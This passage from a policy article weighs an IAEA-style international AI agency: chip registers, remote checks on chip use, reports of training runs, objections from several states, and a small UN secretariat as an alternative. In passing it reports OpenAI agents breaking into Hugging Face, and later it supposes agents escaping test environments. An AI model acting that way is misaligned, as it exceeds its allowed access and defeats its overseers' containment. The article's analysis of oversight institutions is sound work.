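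So the agency would have to detect the loss of about 1% of the country's chips, and today's controls are far less accurate than that. A 2025 study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024.

Counting chips also doesn't show how they are used. The same chips can forecast the weather or train a model that finds weaknesses in power grids, so inspectors would need a second check on their use. In one proposal that Belfield describes, an auditor sends a mathematical challenge to chips picked at random. If a chip responds late, it may be in use for an unreported training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing.

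| Method | Nuclear equivalent | Does it exist in November 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Records of who owns chips | Reports on stocks and shipments | Partly: sales records and export licences, but no international register |
| Data-centre inspections | Visits to reactors and fuel plants | No international inspections; export officials visit some buyers |
| Remote checks on chip use | Seals and cameras | Only as research and early products |
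| Reports of large training runs | Declarations by states | In the EU, for models that companies place on its market; no international system |

The EU requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing $10^{25}$ operations, or of learning that it will. The United States had a similar federal requirement at $10^{26}$ when Belfield was writing, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. An agency could start by collecting such reports from countries that already require them, though there are currently few to collect.

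Better algorithms would undermine this scheme, just as they would undermine a treaty's limit on training. Belfield acknowledges this and adds that spreading training over many smaller sites would also undermine it. The scheme would also miss dangers that arise after training. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on models the company had already built, and it had no reason to hide their training. An inspector would have had to examine how OpenAI supervised its agents, which is closer to a safety inspection at a nuclear power station than to counting plutonium. The IAEA mostly leaves safety inspections to national regulators.

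### Objections to an inspecting agency

Hatz surveys critics of the nuclear comparison, who point out that AI has uses throughout the economy, is harder to detect, changes quickly and comes largely from private companies. Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy told Lenta.ru that an IAEA for AI is unlikely because the technology's spread is so hard to control. A thief can copy a finished model in hours, which is impossible with plutonium, and a company can publish one for anyone to download.

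The usual proposal is for inspectors to monitor chips, which, unlike models, can't be downloaded. This works well for models that haven't been built yet, but not for those already in circulation. An agency could help protect models that exist but aren't yet in circulation by setting security standards. According to Belfield, no AI company in 2024 was secure enough to be likely to stop criminal gangs or insiders from stealing its models.

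Companies also have secrets that inspectors might leak, especially if some of the inspectors come from a rival country. The IAEA has long faced this problem at uranium enrichment plants, whose machinery is both commercially valuable and useful for making bombs. Operators can hide sensitive equipment as long as inspectors can still check what they came to check. Protecting AI companies' secrets this way would be fairly easy if inspectors only had to count the chips in a building, but much harder if they had to judge whether a model was dangerous, since they would need to use the model and perhaps study how it works. Hatz cites research by Ding on American nuclear safety cooperation with Russia and China, which found that sharing more complex technologies required a high degree of trust.

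A further objection is that governments would keep military sites closed to inspectors, as they do with nuclear technology. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states voluntarily let the IAEA into some civilian sites but not into their weapons programmes. Other countries are allowed to take material out of safeguards for submarine reactors. The IAEA can still record that the material has left, and an AI agency could likewise record when chips move from a company to a defence ministry. Other states would then know how many chips the ministry had, but not how it was using them. However, the owner of a data centre with both civilian and military customers could cite the military ones to keep inspectors out of the whole building.

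Nabil, in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, objects to a single agency on other grounds. He argues that the big powers broadly agree that the spread of nuclear weapons is bad but have no such agreement about AI's long-term risks, and that autonomous weapons, surveillance and economic development need different remedies. He would set up working groups within existing UN bodies and consider specialised institutions later. His argument is strong against an agency for AI in general, but weaker against one that only keeps a chip register or collects reports of training runs. His example of how hard it is to reach agreement is the talks on autonomous weapons, which working groups have conducted.

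The most immediate obstacle is the United States. The White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council in September that his country rejects any "globalist scheme of control", according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*. DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”* reports that Stubb prefers an agency within the UN but wanted to keep other options open so that nobody would reject it just for being under the UN, and that Støre suggested the G7 and G20 take up the subject. A different venue might help a little, but the administration objects to the agency's power as well as to its place in the UN.

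China does not oppose international oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), although it did not sign the Finnish and Norwegian call. It would probably object to Belfield's full plan, in which the United States leads the main project to build frontier AI and other countries need certification to buy chips. Boudreaux and colleagues warn, drawing on the Baruch Plan, that rivals will not regard a scheme as fair if it locks in one country's lead.

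Hatz replies to critics that the nuclear comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it can show why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. The history also suggests what an agency might offer in return for access, since the IAEA helped countries obtain nuclear technology. According to Xinhua, participants at the Barbados summit proposed shared regional pools of AI chips for countries that lack them. An agency could run these pools and require countries that use them to report large training runs. That might attract Kenya or Barbados, but it would give the United States and China no reason to join.

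### A small secretariat instead

Much of what a working group lacks is staff. A secretariat of perhaps ten specialists inside an existing body, such as the UN's disarmament office, could work on AI between meetings, and it would not need the power to inspect. The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention agreed at a 2006 review conference to set up a similar unit, without having to amend the treaty. The unit was set up with three staff and now has four. It collects the parties' annual reports and helps governments carry out the convention.

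The figures for the secretariat in this table are rough estimates, with about $250,000 a year for each specialist.

| | Working group | Small secretariat | Agency like the IAEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Diplomats, with help from UN officials | About 10 specialists | About 2,500 |
| Cost | About $78,000 extra for the three-day meeting on military AI | About $2.5 million a year | More than €400 million a year |
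| Time to set up | Months | A year or two | Over three years from proposal to statute, decades to full powers |
| Response to an incident | At the next meeting | Within days, if someone reports it | Within hours or days, where inspectors have access |
| Independence | Members follow their governments' instructions | Staff work for the UN, but states set the mandate and budget | Own inspectors, and a board that can outvote a member |

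An AI inspectorate could be much smaller than the IAEA, which also works on medicine, farming and nuclear safety and has well over a thousand sites to check. But it would have to compete for engineers with AI companies, which pay far more than international organisations. A secretariat would have the same problem on a smaller scale.

New organisations can be quick to set up, but that doesn't guarantee that their most important member will stay. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, an article by a former senior OECD official, cites the International Energy Agency, founded after the oil shock of 1973, and the Financial Action Task Force. Its third example is a group of countries that agreed on a minimum corporate tax in 2021, an effort that the article says unravelled after President Trump withdrew the United States.

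An agency's independence matters most when a powerful state is wrong. In March 2003 the IAEA's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme in Iraq, and that documents describing an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were fake. The United States invaded anyway, but the public had a credible second opinion. An AI agency's secretariat could offer something similar only if its mandate let it publish findings without every government's approval.

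An international agency's most useful task would probably be to keep a register of serious AI incidents. Its staff could pass urgent warnings to the countries affected and look for patterns across companies. If several developers reported that agents had escaped from test environments in the same way, the staff could warn other developers before they ran the same kind of test. The agency could also repeat published tests on models that anyone can download. For unreleased models, it would depend on the companies or national testing institutes.

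The General Assembly could create the secretariat by majority vote and fund it from the UN budget. The United States, the largest contributor to that budget, could vote against the secretariat and then withhold some of its dues, and the UN has already been cutting jobs because members have not paid in full. Willing states could fund the secretariat themselves, but it might then hesitate to criticise them.

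The secretariat would also need states to send it information. Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention have agreed to report every year on matters such as high-security laboratories and unusual disease outbreaks, but only about half do so, even though the convention has a unit to remind them.
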